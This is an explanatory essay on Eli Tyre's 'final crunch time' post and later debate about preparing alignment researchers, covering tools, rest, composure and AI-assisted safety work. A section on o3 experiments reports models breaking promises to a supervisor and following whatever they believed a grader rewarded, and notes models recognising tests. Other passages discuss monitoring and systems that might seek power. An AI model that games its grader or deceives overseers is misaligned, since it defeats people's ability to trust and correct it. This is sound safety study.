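# Eli Tyre's "How do we prepare for final crunch time?" and training for a decisive period of AI development

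## What did Eli Tyre ask, and what did he propose?

Eli Tyre published the essay "How do we prepare for final crunch time?" in March 2021 on LessWrong, a public forum where many people who study the risks of advanced AI post and discuss their work. It concerns AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Tyre called the last few months to few years before transformative AI "final crunch time", where transformative AI means AI powerful enough to change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He asked what alignment researchers should learn, practise and set up before that period begins.

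The essay also appeared on the blog Musings and Rough Drafts. Tyre also keeps running notes on LessWrong, where one thread in *Eli's shortform feed* argues that an aim such as reducing existential risk is so far from any feedback that nobody can hold the people pursuing it to account. A reply called this greatly exaggerated in the case of alignment, where it said researchers can get good feedback on their ideas if they make an effort that most people skip. The essay's starting claim also depends on how much feedback researchers can get, and when.

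### The claim he starts from

Tyre opens by paraphrasing a view he sometimes hears, that most alignment work will happen in the final few years, or even months, before transformative AI. On this view, it is hard to tell far in advance which alignment work is any good, because nobody knows what the systems will look like. This gets easier as transformative AI approaches. Once developers have solved most of the hard problems of building such a system, alignment researchers can try their ideas on the kind of system they need to align and quickly see what works. Tyre supposes that this view is true and works out what would follow, but he does not defend it, and other researchers dispute it.

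People who hold the view usually conclude that today's research matters mainly because it makes later, more critical research possible. Tyre thinks this is too narrow. Progress in the field could help a researcher in the last stretch, but so could access to the right systems, already having learned a subject, or a good night's sleep. He argues that if most of the work will come at the end, the job in 2021 is mostly to equip the people who will do it, whether they are the present researchers, their successors or both. That means working out how to train people and where to place them, as well as what to research.

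Tyre credits "something that Ruby Bloom wrote" (Bloom works on the LessWrong site) and the Paul Christiano episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, which covers careers and pressing world problems, as inspiration. Christiano had by then appeared on the podcast twice. The first episode (80,000 Hours, 2018) was released in October 2018. The second, *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), begins with the idea of a message to whatever civilisation might follow human extinction. The first episode matches Tyre's essay much more closely.

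In that first conversation Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, imagined a period of one to two years in which people would be "really scrambling", because many of them would by then see a serious problem and want to fix it. He told 80,000 Hours that work done now keeps its value if it complements what people do during the scramble, such as understanding the nature of the problem, learning how difficult it is, and setting up institutions that are ready to invest in it. A simple head start loses value over time because other people would rediscover the same things. A year's lead today might be worth eleven months after five years and eight months after ten. Tyre's list can be read as a search for more complements in Christiano's sense.

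The starting claim is closer to an opinion that Christiano reported than to one he held. He said that most people in machine learning feel they will not really know how a system works until they build it, so they see little use in detailed plans. Although they thought it unproductive, Christiano was trying to write down schemes in advance that would keep working however capable the systems became.

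### The seven headings

Tyre labels the essay "Brainstorming and first draft thoughts". Many of his suggestions end in a question mark, one list ends in "???", and he introduces another as "probably bad". He twice asks readers for more ideas. The sections under the essay's seven headings vary a good deal in length and in how sure he is of their contents.

Tyre begins with access, saying in one sentence that alignment researchers must work with the most capable AI of the day and hold positions from which their results can enter AI systems as developers deploy them. Tyre treats the value of everything else as dependent on this access but does not say how to get it. Christiano had treated the two needs separately. He told 80,000 Hours that a team seeking technical understanding should have good machine learning expertise around it but does not have to be at the most advanced laboratory, while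 a team that wants to influence how a powerful system is built has to help build it. He hoped researchers would not have to pick the right company long in advance and could move as the danger came nearer. Tyre's premise sets a stricter requirement for technical work, because researchers who learn mainly by testing the newest systems need access to them.

Under "A different kind of work", Tyre explains why most alignment research in 2021 was abstract and theoretical. Some researchers believed that patches do not last, because a system trained out of one visible fault can move to the nearest unblocked behaviour, which may be a fault that nobody can recognise. They wanted to understand intelligence and alignment at close to the level of mathematical proof. Christiano had described the same attitude at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment research group, where people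 felt that concrete proposals only patched holes in something that was fundamentally not going to work. Researchers also stayed with theory because they had no powerful systems to experiment on.

The practical obstacle shrinks in the final stretch because researchers would then have systems built along the same lines as the ones they must align, and capable enough to fail in inventive ways. Tyre replies to people who distrust patches that theory often follows engineering skill. Researchers could try many approaches on moderately powerful systems, discover new ones by tinkering, and then build a solid theory from much richer data about what seems to work.

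He sketches a research set-up for doing this, in three parts:

- A sandbox would let researchers quickly build many AI designs, combine them and train them in different ways. It would include a full suite of interpretability tools, which are methods for finding out what goes on inside a trained network. Researchers would apply a safety scheme, change the conditions, and watch both the behaviour and the reasoning that result.
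- A second AI, which Tyre calls a "meta AI", would observe every experiment in the sandbox and learn general principles of alignment from them. Researchers would then turn interpretability tools on this AI and read out patterns that they could not have found unaided. It might also help design the experiments, so as to get the best data for testing its hypotheses.
- A theorem prover, a program that derives and checks formal proofs, would put those principles into exact form and work out their implications. The product would be a set of precise criteria for judging AI designs.

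The proposal addresses the worry about patches by starting with trial and error and ending with something close to proof. It relies on interpretability twice, once to see what the experimental systems are doing and once to extract what the second AI has learned. If the tools do not work on a capable network, researchers end up with a second opaque system and no explanation of the first. Tyre does not discuss that difficulty. He does say that the closest existing work, the experiments that the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind had published, was still far from the fast tinkering he had in mind. He advises forecasting what research will look like in the final stretch and finding ways to practise it early.

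The third heading is knowledge. Tyre's reasoning is that nobody will want to spend the last months studying a field they could have studied years before. His obvious candidates are machine learning, machine learning interpretability and all the existing mathematics of intelligence, such as probability theory and causality. He adds some less obvious ones, each with a question mark: neuroscience, computer security, mechanism design (the study of rules that lead self-interested participants to a desired result) and geopolitics, which would matter if the best technical approach turned out to depend on the balance of power.

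Tyre briefly lists some goals for research methodology but gives no detail. He wants teams to notice as early as possible that a line of research leads nowhere, to find and remove their blind spots, and to work well together. He also wants them to be able to look at a problem afresh and form new hypotheses when an existing theory has narrowed what they see.

To improve productivity, Tyre says researchers should deal with procrastination and poor sleep now, so they don't lose hours to them later. He also suggests that for a week or a month each year, they try to get as much research done as possible, regardless of cost. His example is a paid companion who stays close by so he can talk through a problem as soon as he gets stuck. He had tried a cheaper version, a list of people he could call. He thought a full salary wasn't worth paying in ordinary life but would be in the final stretch. A rehearsal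 would teach researchers how to spend money to get more research done, and might reveal a few expenses worth keeping the rest of the time.

Tyre treats rest the same way. Ambitious people often work past the point where another hour does harm, and even those who know this may grudgingly take only the minimum rest they need to function. Tyre wants each person to find the amount of rest that yields the most total output, and to find it now by binary search, which means trying a value in the middle of the range, discarding the worse half and repeating. As an example, he cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, who once mused that he should perhaps take two days off between research days because his work seemed better after two days' rest. That schedule gives seven research days in three weeks, compared with fifteen on an ordinary schedule, so it increases total output only if a rested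 day yields more than twice as much as an ordinary one.

Under the sixth heading, on new tools, Tyre expects AI tools that radically change thinking and research to appear at least once a month near the end. He expects most people to keep using only the features they know from older tools. He suggests that researchers could settle early on a flexible working interface whose underlying capabilities can change without disrupting their habits. They could also compete at exploiting unfamiliar tools, or practise on weak versions of tools they can already foresee. Some people could work full-time on turning advances in AI into practical workflows and teaching them to researchers, and an AI assistant might be trained to do the same. He also wonders whether trying new tools while on psychedelics might loosen old habits of mind.

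Tyre's last topic is staying grounded. He imagines a few hundred people working while the whole future depends on them, the world changes around them and their chances look poor. He fears that some would deceive themselves about the situation and that others would become frantic or depressed. They would need a virtue he has no name for, which combines courage, groundedness and a determination that does not rely on denial. He says he does not know how to cultivate it, but guesses that meditation or exposure to real physical danger might help. He also suggests studying cultures whose members had to act while their own and their families' lives were at risk.

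### Quick decisions and slow preparation

The essay partly supports how readers often remember it, as advice on getting one's bearings fast and deciding quickly. In the section on tools, Tyre asks people to use each new tool as soon as it arrives, and he proposes practicing this. His mention of tough calls in the section on staying grounded also gives some support, but he asks that people make those calls sanely and says nothing there about speed.

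Most of the rest takes a long time. Learning the mathematics of intelligence is slow, and finding the best pattern of rest takes many weeks of trials. The imagined set-up is meant to produce quick experiments, but the purpose of those experiments is to develop a careful theory. The ambiguity comes partly from the length of the period Tyre had in mind. A final stretch of three years leaves room for a research programme, but if it lasts only three months, researchers could spend much of it getting oriented.

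### The name

Yudkowsky had earlier called the present "crunch time for the whole human species" and compared it to the hour before a final exam, when everyone studies as much as they can. Tyre meant his title as a play on this. He added "final" to refer to the last stretch, and wrote that plain "crunch time" still meant this century. He also kept the exam comparison, in which studying is already urgent, and asked how people could prepare for the exam now.

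In December 2022, after LessWrong members nominated the essay for the site's yearly review, Tyre wrote that he wished he had chosen different words. He had explained the term in one sentence, but readers dropped "final" and used "crunch time" only for the future period, losing Yudkowsky's point that crunch time is now. The later post *Slowing AI*, for example, uses "crunch time" for the period shortly before developers deploy critical models.

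Tyre was inclined to rewrite the piece as "How do we prepare for the AI endgame?", but he had doubts about that too. He associated "endgame" with the closing moves of a grand strategy among rival players, and "crunch time" with people frantically trying to understand events and hack together a passable solution. He thought the second was closer to what researchers should prepare for, a remark that supports the popular reading of the essay more than most of its text does. He also worried that changing the terms might do harm once people had learned the old ones. One reader replied that the wording was fine because the final part had already begun.

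### The LessWrong review

In the yearly review, members judge posts again after some time has passed. The organisers explained in *The 2021 Review Phase* that a nominated post needs at least one written review to reach the final vote. Members nominated 452 posts from 2021, of which 149 received a review, and 238 people voted. Tyre's essay came 116th. It is listed under its original title in *Voting Results for the 2021 Review*, as number 115 because the list starts from zero.

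That is a low place among the finalists, though two thirds of the nominated posts never became finalists. Small differences in rank mean little that far down. The organiser, who awarded the prizes using a score that gave triple weight to members with a high reputation on the site, described in *Prizes for the 2021 Review* two outstanding posts, then a cluster of six or seven, then a smooth tail of pretty good posts with no clear cutoff. Voters were plainly interested in the years Tyre was writing about, since they put "What 2026 looks like", a forecast of AI progress, in ninth place.

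## Will most of the useful alignment work be done late?

Tyre's starting assumption requires both that researchers learn much more from late AI systems than from early ones and that they have enough time with the late systems to use what they learn. The first claim has gained some support since 2021, but the second is harder to defend.

### Why late systems might teach more

A researcher who wants to know whether a training method prevents deception needs a system that can deceive. Until such systems exist, researchers use stand-ins, such as a smaller model or an artificial task that imitates one feature of the danger, and they can't be sure the results carry over. Tyre expected late systems to be capable enough, and similar enough to the real thing, to reduce that doubt. In late 2025, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thought the hard part was still to come. In *Alignment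 remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but said he remained very worried about future ones.

One LessWrong contributor estimated that 90% of the real work will happen between training the first model that could cause a catastrophe if handled carelessly and starting to use that model inside the company. Each day of delay might cost the company a billion dollars in revenue, and it might employ far fewer safety researchers than the whole field has today. Their time would be so scarce that it is worth spending months beforehand to save them days, or even hours. The contributor compared present experiments to training soldiers with rubber bullets. The exact results mean little, but the experiments help researchers choose which technique to try first, produce reusable software, and show who is good at which kind of work.

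The 90% is a guess, and the gap could be far shorter than the months or years Tyre had in mind. Other LessWrong users worried that people may trust a misleading experiment too much and enter the decisive period confident in wrong conclusions, which the contributor admitted was a real danger. They also raised the possibility that there may be no clear gap, because a company that keeps adding and swapping parts of a larger system might not notice until well afterwards that the whole had become dangerous.

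### The objections under Tyre's post

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in the comments that people who postpone basic research will later say it is too late to do any. Raemon, who works on LessWrong, answered that this missed the point of the post. Raemon was right about what Tyre wrote, since nearly everything on Tyre's list is something to do in advance. Yudkowsky's prediction still applies to anyone who waits because they expect most of the useful work to be done late, especially if they put off basic theory, which may take years to mature.

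Daniel Filan, another alignment researcher, disputed Tyre's picture of the field as mostly abstract, pointing out that much of the research in 2021 was already concrete. Tyre himself had acknowledged some early experiments, so early and late work differ in degree, and researchers have no reason to wait for crunch time before experimenting.

Donald Hobson questioned the claim about evidence. He doubted that good alignment work would be any easier to recognise a week before transformative AI. He also could not think of any safety research that was possible with OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) but not with GPT-1 (2018), although GPT-3 was more than a thousand times as large. Hobson could be right about recognition even if he is wrong about the research, because a more capable model may allow new experiments and still leave researchers unable to tell whether a solution works.

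### What the o3 experiments add

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one training run. The run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. In this kind of reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

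The researchers wanted to know whether the model did what its users and developers intended or what it believed the grader would reward. These usually coincide, so to tell them apart, the researchers changed what the model believed. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards one thing and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy follows the grader, the model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader.

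They began with matters of programming taste, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew between the early and late versions, though of the four main tests, two showed clear growth and two were mixed. The model's preferences changed much less when the documents set users, leadership and European law against one another, with no grader involved.

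The researchers then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then choose between keeping its word and completing the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
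| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had already broken its promise about 87% of the time before it read the documents, so they did not teach it to lie. It mostly stopped breaking the promise once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second test, which put the model under pressure to falsify reports.

Someone who had only the early version would have seen a weak effect and might have dropped the subject. GPT-1 could not have been tested, since it could not carry out programming tasks. This counts against Hobson's remark as a general rule, though researchers can sometimes see a late failure earlier by producing it on purpose. Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, and a version of it that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. On one programming habit, the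 average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the ordinary model and 86 in the version trained to cheat.

Hobson's doubt about recognising good work has held up better. A model that pursues high scores will also do well on alignment tests, so a good result means less once the model can work out what the tester wants. In one example that Højmark and colleagues selected, GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, interpreted a conflict between the grader and the user as a test and wrote the code the user would prefer. Ajeya Cotra, who once led technical AI safety grantmaking at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there were no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control.

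In October 2026, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of its own models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so it is weaker evidence than a full investigation. If they are right, five years of increasingly realistic systems had not yet given outsiders much reason to rely on alignment methods. Limited capabilities also stop being a reassurance in the period when Tyre's premise implies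 the best research will be done.

### If AI does much of the late work

Tyre wrote mainly about human researchers with better tools. Many people now expect AI systems to do much of the late research themselves, and that research could far exceed anything humans do beforehand. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's short 2025 LessWrong post, *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, argued that the value of present work then depends on how human and AI effort combine.

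Suppose humans contribute 1 unit of research and AI contributes 1,000. If the contributions add, the total is 1 + 1,000 = 1,001. Doubling the human contribution raises it to 1,002, a gain of about 0.1%, so direct research by people today hardly matters. If the contributions multiply, the total is 1 × 1,000 = 1,000, and doubling the human contribution raises it to 2,000.

The human number in the multiplicative model represents understanding more than hours worked. People direct the AI systems, supervise them and judge what they produce, much as a professor does with graduate students. Those who understand the subject better get more out of the same systems. One reader added that human competence can be negative. If the human number is −1 instead of 1, the same AI effort produces −1,000, which means a lot of work in the wrong direction.

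Neither model will fit every task. A program can check a formal proof without an expert's help, so research that ends in such proofs may come close to the additive case. But deciding whether the proof covers the danger that matters still takes someone who understands that danger, so the multiplicative model seems to fit that task better.

Another reader doubted that human understanding would be the bottleneck for long, and expected the limit to be how powerful a model people dare to use. The best preparation would then be better oversight, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning, so that people can use a stronger model without a greater risk of catastrophe. In the arithmetic above, this raises the 1,000 instead of the 1, and it helps with every research problem at once. A critic replied that nobody can hold the chance of catastrophe constant without measuring it, which nobody can do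 yet, and that measuring it would take the kind of basic progress the proposal puts second. The reader suggested comparing plans that leave the safety team equally worried. This is workable, but the result would still depend on human judgement, in this case the team's.

AI labour also takes time to put to use. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, described what he considered an optimistic case, in which AI makes safety work three times as productive for one year and ten times as productive for another. Slow adoption, safety precautions and the difficulty of speeding up this kind of work might halve the benefit, leaving about six extra years of research. On those figures, if researchers reduced the loss to a quarter by preparing early, they would gain about three more years.

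### Turning AI labour to protection

Cotra set out a plan for using this labour in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in October 2025 and published in February 2026. She imagined the point at which AI systems do all or nearly all of the research and engineering that produce better AI. Progress that might otherwise take ten years or more could then take a year or two, or even six months. This is the start of an intelligence explosion, which is very fast AI progress caused by AI systems improving their successors. The systems might not yet be very dangerous, but much more dangerous ones could follow soon.

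Cotra wants society to use that interval to move as much AI labour as possible from improving AI to protecting people from the next generation of AI systems. Some of that labour would go to alignment. AI could also find and fix weaknesses in critical software before attackers exploit them, develop defences against new diseases, and help people negotiate and make better collective decisions.

She also favours slowing down. She told 80,000 Hours that if the transition would take one year by default, she would rather it took ten or more. A full pause would cut the share of AI labour that goes into further AI progress from nearly 100% to zero, and she points out that society could choose any share in between. Her plan also gives people something useful to do with the extra time a pause would provide.

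The plan needs a window that people can notice as they approach it and that lasts at least six months or a year without drastic measures. If a system went from ordinary competence to extreme superintelligence within days or weeks, nobody would have time to redirect anything. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold, which gives some reason to take the timing seriously.

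The AI systems must also be good at more than AI research. Cotra described an unlucky order of events in which they become brilliant at improving AI while still useless for anything else, so people know that time is short but have no AI help. She thought much safety research was similar enough to ordinary machine learning research for AI to do it early, while philosophy, negotiation and policy design might lag behind. As a partial remedy, she suggested having the systems use their skill at AI research to improve in their weak areas.

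The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that misalignment would spoil alignment research more than the other uses of AI. Cotra disagreed, arguing that a system that wanted to take power would also have a motive to do poor work on biological defence, or on anything else that made people harder to defeat. So the plan depends on methods for getting reliable work out of systems that people do not fully trust. Having humans check everything would slow progress to the speed of their checking, but checking too little may give the systems the power to take control. Cotra was fairly optimistic about managing this with early systems.

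Cotra thought the most likely failure was that companies would redirect too little of their AI labour to safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to use AI to help make later AI safe, but she said they had made no real commitment about how much. They will also face intense pressure from rivals. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 very able people might put 100 of them, or 0.1%, on safety. That could still be more than its human safety staff, but she considered it small given how fast everything else would be moving. She hoped companies would raise the share gradually, because large organisations are bad at changing direction suddenly. A law that fixed the share would have to define safety research, and regulators would need deep technical knowledge to enforce it.

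Evidence since the interview is mixed. Cotra reported in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both said they were slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety, after a series of incidents with misaligned models. A month later, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarised a dispute between Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin's complaints included Anthropic's heavy spending on computing to speed up its own AI research, and its decision to drop unilateral commitments to slow or stop if it could not show that the risks were under control. Amodei called the spending ordinary business, defended the policy change as necessary for flexibility, and listed costly steps the company had taken for safety, such as delaying a model. The summary does not give the share of AI labour that goes to safety, which is what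 Cotra's prediction is about.

### What cannot wait

Even if a plan relies on late AI labour, some work has to start early. Cotra's example was stockpiling protective equipment and vaccines, which takes a long time. AI may also become capable of the harms the stockpile is meant to guard against before it can help much with the stockpiling. For example, a system might be able to design an excellent mask in an afternoon but not run the factories needed to make billions of them.

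The best defence of Yudkowsky's complaint about postponed basic research is that some research takes a long time because its steps must be done in order. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has distinguished this kind of work from work that many people can do in parallel. A thousand extra researchers, human or artificial, help much less with sequential work. AI that thinks faster could finish the steps sooner, but it would still have to wait for slow experiments and for people to agree on what the results mean.

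In a 2014 essay, the philosopher Toby Ord discussed the general question of when to work on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential). People see a danger more clearly as it gets nearer, so he favoured leaving much of the detailed work on particular risks until later. He thought that choosing a direction, improving one's own abilities and building up the field were worth more early, because they improve all the work that follows. His view supports most of Tyre's advice even if Tyre's premise is not entirely true.

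William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued in their 2025 paper on preparing for an intelligence explosion that people cannot always leave its problems to future AI, because some decisions will come early and be hard to reverse. One such decision is who controls the first very powerful systems, since that affects whom later AI advice will serve.

A reply to Gietelink Oldenziel applied similar reasoning to a researcher's choice of projects. It recommended working now on the oversight needed to use AI research safely, and on subjects that AI will be slow to speed up, such as policy and very conceptual questions. It also recommended problems that a few years of human effort might turn into a form AI can handle. Its example was the theoretical work of the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded. Large engineering projects are better candidates for delay. If AI will soon make such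 a project much faster, a researcher might do ten small projects in six months and then the large one in two months, instead of spending seven months on the large one.

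## Which skills can a researcher train in advance?

Training takes time away from research, so it is worthwhile only if enough time remains to use what the researcher learns. This is easiest to judge for new tools, which Tyre expected to arrive at least once a month near the end.

### New tools

A researcher spends about as long learning a tool whether it stays useful for a month or for ten years. The faster new tools arrive, the less time the researcher has to make up the hours spent learning each one. Tyre therefore wanted researchers to get used to picking up tools with almost no learning period.

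A simple illustration, which is not Tyre's, gives a sense of the numbers. Suppose a researcher normally produces one unit of work a week. Learning a tool takes L weeks, during which the researcher produces nothing. Output then rises by a fraction g until week T, when a new tool replaces this one. Without the tool, the researcher produces T units. With it, the total is (1 + g) × (T − L), so learning pays only if

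g > L / (T − L)

| Weeks spent learning (L) | Week of replacement (T) | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 156 (three years) | 1.3% |
| 2 | 26 | 8.3% |
| 2 | 4 | 100% |
| 1 | 4 | 33% |

The same formula applies to other kinds of training. A week of training that makes someone 5% more productive is worth the time only if more than 21 weeks remain. It would be a mistake at the start of a three-month final stretch, but three years before the end it would add almost eight weeks' worth of work.

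The formula assumes that nothing learned carries over to the next tool, but in practice some habits do, such as writing clear instructions or checking results. If half of the learning carries over, the learning time for a new tool falls from two weeks to one, and a tool that lasts four weeks needs a gain of 33% instead of 100%. Several of Tyre's suggestions, including a stable interface and full-time teachers of new workflows, are ways to reduce L.

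A researcher also has to estimate g, and people do this badly. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 experienced programmers. They worked on 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in software projects they had contributed to for about five years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. Before the trial, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI.

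The time it takes to learn a new tool may explain part of the slowdown. Most of the programmers used Cursor, an AI code editor, but only 44% had tried it before, and METR gave them only basic training. The programmers also knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add. The trial was not designed to separate these causes, so we can't tell from it how long a learner should expect to be slow.

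METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. The ten who had taken part in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, though the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the developers who expected AI to help them most often refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of the developers it surveyed also held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this bias worse.

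In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and estimated an average speed-up of 6%. The estimate was 12% for tasks where developers had predicted a large gain, and 25% for the developer who gained most. The 25% is probably partly due to chance, since it is the highest of 57 noisy estimates. But the 12% suggests that developers had some idea of where AI would help, even if they misjudged how much.

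Timing the work is a better way to judge a tool than relying on impressions. One exercise discussed in the comments on Tyre's post was a timed comparison of Elicit, an AI research assistant, with Google. Researchers could do the same with any new tool in an afternoon, though such a short test only measures how well the tool works for a beginner and misses any gains that come with practice.

Estimates for the leading AI companies are higher than METR's. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made research engineering there about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026 and about 1.6 times as fast soon afterwards. The later figure would mean about 38% less time per task, but both figures are one observer's judgement. In July 2026 METR still found it hard to tell how much AI was speeding up AI research.

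### How OpenAI's researchers adopted agents

OpenAI's researchers have taken up new tools quickly, though Tyre feared most people would be slow to do so. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's tool for running AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. In June 2026 the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much AI output as in November 2025. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). By October the figure was $2,400, according to a later OpenAI study reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

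Success rates also rose, which matters because people can use a tool heavily without using it well. Between March and October, the share of researchers' tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The Rundown AI noted that the mix of tasks had also changed, so part of the increase may come from researchers choosing better what to hand over. That complicates any measurement of the models, but choosing what to delegate is also a large part of learning to use agents.

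The choice matters because the agents' performance varies widely by task. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex tasks in writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model. A researcher who knows this can avoid a lot of wasted effort. But this knowledge may be out of date after the next model, so it is closer to the four-week row of the table than to the three-year one.

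People outside OpenAI have adopted agents more slowly and less evenly. Johnston and colleagues found that 26.6% of Codex users used "skills", which are reusable instructions for a complex workflow that one person can write for others. Sharing skills serves some of the same purpose as Tyre's full-time teachers. If ten researchers each spend two weeks learning a tool, the group loses 20 weeks of work, but it loses less than six if one researcher spends two weeks and writes instructions that the other nine can learn in two days.

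### Rest and effort

Tyre's advice to find the amount of rest that maximises output assumes that working longer eventually stops increasing output. The economist John Pencavel tested this in *The Productivity of Working Hours* (2015), using records of British munitions workers in the First World War, most of them women. He found that output rose in proportion to hours up to roughly 49 hours a week, and more slowly after that. Workers produced little more in 70 hours than in 56.

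The general pattern probably holds for research, but the numbers may differ. Munitions workers did repetitive physical work, and someone could count what they made each week. A tired researcher might do harm earlier, by choosing a bad experiment that occupies a team for a month. But people can do some routine research tasks reasonably well even when they are too tired to think of anything new.

Sleep experiments are closer to mental work. In a study published in 2003, Hans Van Dongen and colleagues limited healthy adults to a fixed amount of sleep each night for two weeks. By the end, those allowed six hours or less did as badly on tests of attention and memory as people who had gone up to two nights without sleep. They were largely unaware of the decline and, like METR's programmers, could not judge their own performance by how it felt.

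This is a problem for Tyre's binary search, which needs a reliable measurement at each step. Suppose a researcher's weekly output typically varies by half of its average, which seems modest for research. The researcher would need about 200 weeks on each of two schedules for a 10% difference in output to be twice its standard error, and eight weeks on each for a 50% difference. Personal trials can therefore reveal a serious mistake, such as chronic lack of sleep, but not an exact optimum. Most people would do better to start with ordinary hours and enough sleep, and change them only if the benefit is obvious.

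Tyre gave a companion's full salary as an example of an expense for his yearly period of research regardless of cost. OpenAI's spending on agents has since far exceeded that. At list prices, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 over 250 working days, and Udinmwen reported daily bills of up to $23,000 for the heaviest users. In a survey of 101 people at the company, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents.

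For a researcher with a small budget, a working week at the median OpenAI rate would cost $12,000, a fairly cheap way to find out what more money could buy. More than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents running at once, and someone who has only ever used one does not know whether they can keep track of four. The week could also reveal that the researcher has too few good ideas for the agents to work on. Tyre offered no evidence that such periods work. The experiment should not involve losing sleep, because an exhausted researcher would learn little about what money can do.

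### Composure over hours, months and years

In the comments, the AI safety researcher Nora Ammann split Tyre's unnamed virtue of staying grounded according to how long an emergency lasts. In a crisis lasting minutes or hours, like those firefighters and emergency doctors face, the main danger is freezing. People can practise the necessary actions until they become automatic, and perhaps also snapping out of a freeze. But Ammann had gathered from people in such jobs that most people either freeze or function, and she didn't know how much training could change this. She was not excited about alignment researchers doing a lot of drills, since she thought other abilities would matter more, and she warned that very intense exercises can cause psychological harm.

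Research on stress training is somewhat more encouraging. In a typical programme, trainers explain how stress affects people, teach ways of coping, and have trainees practise under gradually increasing pressure. In a 1996 review, Teri Saunders and colleagues combined 37 studies of one such method, with 1,837 participants. Receiving the training had a correlation of about 0.3 with better performance under stress and about 0.5 with lower performance anxiety, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In a 2001 experiment, James Driskell and colleagues found that the benefits carried over to a new task or a new source of stress.

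So training can probably help with acute pressure more than Ammann expected. It is much less clear that researchers will face that kind of pressure. The experiments used short tasks with a known right answer, while a researcher who sees a strange result from a powerful model may have to work out whether anything is wrong.

Ammann's second time scale was weeks and months, for which she drew on time-sensitive COVID-19 work in spring 2020. She thought this was harder than an acute crisis because people have to figure out what to do and can't fall back on drilled habits. They also have to manage their energy so that they can still think clearly in the third month. She was surprised by how much depended on whether people in the group could communicate well, find others with the right skills and hand work over to them. She suggested collecting lessons from those who had worked on such projects,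 which would take little effort and might be more useful than inventing exercises.

Ammann expected the hardest part of a crunch time lasting several years to be living with deep uncertainty while the stakes are enormous. She thought meditation could help people do this without looking away from the truth, as Tyre had also guessed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, and the writer Kaj Sotala discussed whether armies teach meditation, since they would have a strong reason to if it keeps people steady in danger.

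Anthony Zanesco and colleagues (2019) tested a short mindfulness course on 120 members of US special operations forces. Those who took it over four weeks improved on tests of attention and working memory compared with people who had no training, while a two-week version helped less. The comparison group took no other course instead, so some of the benefit could have come from the trainers' attention or from expecting to improve.

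Later evidence makes that explanation more plausible. Tim Whitfield and colleagues (2022) combined 45 randomised studies of mindfulness programmes and found an average benefit of 0.15 standard deviations on tests of thinking. If the scores follow a bell curve, this would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. The programmes did better than no training but not better than other activities, such as another course. These tests don't measure whether someone stays honest with themselves for years under terrible pressure, which is what Tyre cared about. Meditation is reasonable for an interested researcher to try, but the evidence is too weak to recommend it to everyone.

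### What an emergency should change

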